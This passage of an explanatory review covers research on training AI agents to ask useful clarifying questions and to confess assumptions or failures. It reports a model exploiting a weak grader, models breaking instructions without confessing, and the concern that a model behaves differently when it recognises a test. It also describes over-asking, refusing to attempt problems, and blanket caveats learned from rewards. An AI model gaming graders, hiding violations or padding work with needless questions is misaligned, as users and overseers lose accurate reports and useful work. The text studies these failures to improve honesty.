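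Feng and colleagues also reduced the variation in admissions by penalising the model for drifting from its earlier behaviour on failed attempts. The penalty lowered the number of puzzles that 1.5-billion-parameter models solved, though 7-billion-parameter models solved slightly more. In eight runs with a 32-billion-parameter model, admission rates ranged from 6% to 63% on a cautious measure, but puzzle-solving also varied widely. Admitting a failed sum is easier than disclosing a misread code, because the model can check the sum by arithmetic.

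### Rewarding questions by their value

Developers can directly reward an agent for asking questions, but they first have to decide which questions are worth asking. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) measured this for software repair. They took 112 bug reports that experts had marked as badly underspecified and sorted the missing information into six kinds: error information, expected behaviour, implementation details, external references, steps to reproduce the bug, and the software version or environment.

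They then removed different combinations of these kinds of information from complete bug reports and had an agent attempt 700 of the altered versions. The agent succeeded on 23.7% of them, compared with 43.8% of the complete reports. They used Shapley values to work out how much each kind of information contributed to the difference. A Shapley value is the average improvement from adding one kind of information, taken over every order in which all the kinds could be added.

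For example, suppose an agent solves 20% of tasks when given neither an error message nor a version number, 35% with just the message, 25% with just the version and 44% with both. The message adds 15 points if it comes first and 19 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 17. The version adds 5 or 9 points, so its value is 7. The two values add up to the full 24-point gain.

Six kinds of information can be combined in many ways, so Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict success from the kinds present and used it to calculate the values. Error information had the highest value at 0.183, followed by implementation details at 0.098. Expected behaviour scored 0.057 and external references 0.036. The uncertainty intervals overlapped, so the ranking is tentative.

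These values became part of a reward for an 8-billion-parameter model that writes questions before a separate agent starts the repair. Using the outcome of the repair as the reward would have been too expensive, because every training step would have required complete agent runs. Instead, another language model scored each set of questions in four stages:

1. How many of the questions does the bug report leave unanswered?
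2. How many are specific to this bug and different from each other?
3. How many could the user answer, judging by whether the complete report contains the answer?
4. How valuable is the information they ask for, according to the Shapley values?

A set that fell below the threshold at any stage earned nothing, and the others earned the average of their four scores. The order of the stages prevents a model from scoring well for answerability by asking about things it already knows. For example, if a report gives the exit code of a failed build, the user can certainly answer "What exit code does the build return?", but the model already has that information.

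The researchers tested the result on 250 underspecified bug reports, with GPT-5 playing the user. The table also shows what happened when they left out part of the training.

| Source of the questions | Tasks solved | Questions per task | Answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | – | – |
| GPT-5 Nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 37% |
| Trained model | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37% |
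| Trained without the answerability stage | 24.4% | 2.5 | 34% |
| Trained without the value stage | 32.0% | 2.2 | 39% |
| Trained on example questions only | 24.2% | 1.5 | 38% |
| Complete report, no questions needed | 41.6% | – | – |

The trained model succeeded on only three more tasks than GPT-5, so the two are about equal in success. Its main advantage was asking 41% fewer questions. It used 26% of its questions to ask for error information, compared with 10% for GPT-5. On one bug report, GPT-5 asked only questions that the user couldn't answer, while the trained model asked nothing.

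Vijayvargiya and colleagues describe the result as 88% of the success rate with complete reports. This figure overstates the benefit of asking, because an agent that asks nothing already reaches 54% of that rate. The trained model's questions recovered 75% of the 19.2 points lost to missing information, and GPT-5's recovered 69%.

Even after training, only about a third of the questions were answerable. The rest asked for information that the complete report didn't contain or that the user had already given. The effect of the answerability stage is also hard to interpret. Leaving it out lowered success by 12 points, which the researchers attribute to useless questions cluttering the agent's context. But the share of answerable questions fell by only 3 points. Repeating each training run would show how much of the drop was chance.

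The ranking applies to software bugs, but a developer of data agents could make an equivalent one by hiding different entries of a data dictionary and measuring which omissions cause the most wrong results.

### Rewarding agents for finding gaps

Vijayvargiya and colleagues' model asks all its questions before it starts work. Elfeki and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B on tasks from HiL-Bench, where gaps appear during the work. The model earned 0.3 points for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, it also earned points equal to the share of gaps it had asked about.

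Elfeki and colleagues trained one version of the model on 120 database tasks and another on 120 software tasks, then tested each on 30 new tasks from both fields. Both versions asked more relevant questions, found more gaps and passed more tasks. Each also improved in the field it hadn't trained on, though by less. They conclude that the model learned to recognise uncertainty it couldn't resolve, not just tricks for one kind of task. The transfer supports this, but the two fields shared the same question tool and the same way of planting gaps.

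The reward only weakly discourages unnecessary questions. In a task with four gaps, a question that finds a new gap adds 0.3 plus another 0.25 at the end, while an irrelevant question subtracts 0.1. Asking therefore raises the expected reward whenever the probability of finding a gap is above about 0.15. A model that followed this reward exactly would keep asking even with five irrelevant questions for each useful one. Every HiL-Bench task also contains at least three gaps, so the model had no practice in proceeding without questions when a request is complete.

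*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* describes training that rewards an agent for questions that reduce uncertainty about the user's goal, so a fluent but uninformative question receives little reward.

### Asking more without retraining

Agents fail to ask partly because of how developers organise their work, which developers can change without retraining the model. In *Ask or Assume?* (2026), Edwards and Schuster split a coding agent into one part that watches for signs of missing information and another that explores and edits the code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the split agent solved 69.4% of underspecified software tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent doing both jobs.

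*When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), an article on the study's June revision, gives further results. The same model solved 54.8% of the tasks when it couldn't ask and 70.4% when it had complete instructions, so the divided agent recovered nearly all the loss. It asked questions on 69% of the tasks, averaging 3.1 on each of those. On the rest it solved 76.9%, about the same as the 77.6% solved by an agent that couldn't ask, which suggests that it mostly stayed silent where the missing details didn't matter.

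Kimi K2.6 also reached a 69.4% success rate with the divided design. But it asked on 87% of the tasks and averaged 8.7 questions, so its users would have had to answer many more questions for the same result.

The later *CONTRA* (2026) criticises methods that let the model decide whether to ask, including *Ask or Assume?*, because they often miss necessary questions. Its own method looks for questions whose answers would change the program's behaviour. It scored higher on a combined measure of relevance and coverage with agents built on GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each limited to five questions. The two studies used different benchmarks, so an agent can recover most of its success rate on one set of tasks and still miss important questions on another.

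### Confessions

Questions can't settle every assumption, so developers also need the agent to disclose the ones it made. This is hard to train when a single reward covers many goals. If a grader marks down an answer for admitting a weakness, the model learns to leave the admission out. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to grade the admission separately from the answer, tested on a version of GPT-5 Thinking.

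The model first answers the user as usual. A system message, which comes from the software and not from the user, then asks for a confession about that answer. The confession has three parts:

1. A list of all the explicit and implicit instructions and goals that the answer should have met.
2. An analysis of whether the answer met each one.
3. A list of uncertainties, ambiguities and difficult judgement calls.

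During training, a separate model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. That score has no effect on the reward for the main answer, so admitting a fault does not lower that reward. In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote a word count after each sentence, but some counts were wrong. Its confession stated that it had not met the requirement.

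OpenAI tested the method on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as breaking instructions or exploiting flaws in a grader. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of all cases, including those where it followed instructions. If it had broken instructions in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess 22% of its violations.

In another test, OpenAI deliberately used a weak grader to score both the model's answers and its confessions. The model learned to exploit the grader in its answers, which scored higher as they got worse. But its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly all its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth is usually easier than inventing a consistent story, even when the grader is easy to fool.

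OpenAI acknowledges that the method reveals bad behaviour but doesn't prevent it, and that the experiments were small. *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that training a model to confess changes the same weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that it uses for ordinary work, which could in theory make that work worse. That paper's method instead puts the honest reporter in a separate add-on that stays switched off while the model writes its answer.

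### Assumptions the model never noticed

Almost all of the missed confessions occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised that it had made a mistake. This is the most serious limitation of confessions when it comes to local conventions.

Suppose an agent calculating a mean income decides that 99 means "no answer" and leaves out two incomes. A confession could list this as a judgement call, and the user could overrule it. But if the agent takes 99 for an ordinary income, its confession might read "Goal: calculate the mean. Result: fully met." Rewarding honesty more strongly wouldn't correct the mean, because the agent would already be reporting what it believes.

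Confessions could help in cases like the unclear targets in Ambig-DS, where some agents noted the ambiguity in their traces but seldom invited the user to change the target they had chosen. They would help little with the unclear metrics, because most of the models never acknowledged that ambiguity and so would have had nothing to report.

The model that scores the confession may miss the same assumption and give full marks to a confession that omits it. Developers could avoid this by planting codes whose meanings they know during training, as in a test of an audit. The scoring model would then have a list of the ambiguities a complete confession should include, and the model being trained would practice noticing them.

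A confession is also a separate output that the software has to request, so its important points can serve as flags for the reader only if a developer copies them into the report.

### What developers measure

Release announcements now include claims about disclosure. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8*, published in May 2026, reports that the model is about four times less likely than its predecessor to leave flaws in its own code unmentioned. Early testers also found it more likely to flag uncertainty about its work and less likely to make unsupported claims.

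A fourfold reduction could be a fall from 40% to 10% or from 4% to 1%, and the announcement doesn't give the underlying rates. It also doesn't give the rate of unnecessary comments, and a model could let fewer flaws pass by commenting on everything. Flaws in code are also easier to detect than misread conventions, since a careful programmer can often find a flaw by reading or running the code, whereas code that averages two 99s runs without error even if 99 stands for a missing value.

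Better disclosure doesn't guarantee better questions, since Claude Opus 4.8 scored no higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on HiL-Bench.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises doubts about the methods behind the model's wider safety assessment, reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). One concern is that the model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Another is that the evaluators came largely from the same family of models, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

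Claude Opus 5 followed in July 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes gains in coding and long-running office work. The fourfold figure compares Opus 4.8 with its predecessor and can't be assumed to hold for Opus 5. Feng and colleagues' results are a reason to measure disclosure again for every new model, since different training runs led to similar ability but very different rates of admission.

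### Side effects of rewarding questions and flags

A reward for asking can teach a model to ask too much. One of Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments shows how this could happen, although it rewarded "I don't know" instead of a question. A small model received a guaranteed reward for "I don't know" and a larger one for a correct answer to a maths problem. It initially answered 70% of problems correctly, so for answering to be worthwhile, the reward for a correct answer had to be at least 1.43 times the reward for "I don't know". Above that ratio, the model kept answering. When the ratio was low enough, it learned to attempt at most a fifth of the problems. An agent that receives a guaranteed reward for any question could similarly learn to ask instead of working.

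Rewards for finding faults can also be too large. When an honest verdict of "buggy" earned, on average, three times the reward of an unchecked "correct", Bottman and Oblomkov's two code models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct. When it earned twice the reward, they did about as well as before training. By analogy, an agent rewarded too much for disclosing wrong assumptions might start questioning readings that the data dictionary confirms.

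An agent can satisfy such a reward with less effort by adding the same caveat to every report. Suppose 20 of 100 reports contain a misread code, and the agent gets 1 point for each of those 20 that it flags. An agent that flags every report scores 20 points. A more careful agent that catches 15 of the errors and wrongly flags 5 sound reports scores 15. If the grader deducts a quarter of a point for each needless warning, the first agent scores 0 and the second scores 13.75. The grader should also require a flag to name the code and the other possible reading, so that "some values may have been misinterpreted" earns no credit.

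Questions can also become boilerplate. Before reinforcement learning, Vijayvargiya and colleagues' model often reused generic questions, such as requests for version numbers. The researchers therefore compared its questions across different bug reports and penalised similar ones. The same kind of comparison could detect caveats that an agent copies from one report to the next.

Rewarding an agent based on a simulated user's responses carries a further risk, because the agent learns whatever works on the simulator. In HiL-Bench, the simulated user always knows the answer and gives it immediately. Vijayvargiya and colleagues count a question as answerable if the complete bug report contains the answer, although a real user may know things the report leaves out or may have forgotten the answer. An agent trained this way doesn't learn how to handle an unsure answer or a referral to someone else,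 such as "I think 9 means abroad, but ask Maria."

Developers can have the simulated user sometimes forget, guess wrongly or refer the agent to a colleague. They can also penalize each question according to how long a person would take to answer it. The trained agent then needs testing with real users, some of whom don't know the codes in the files.
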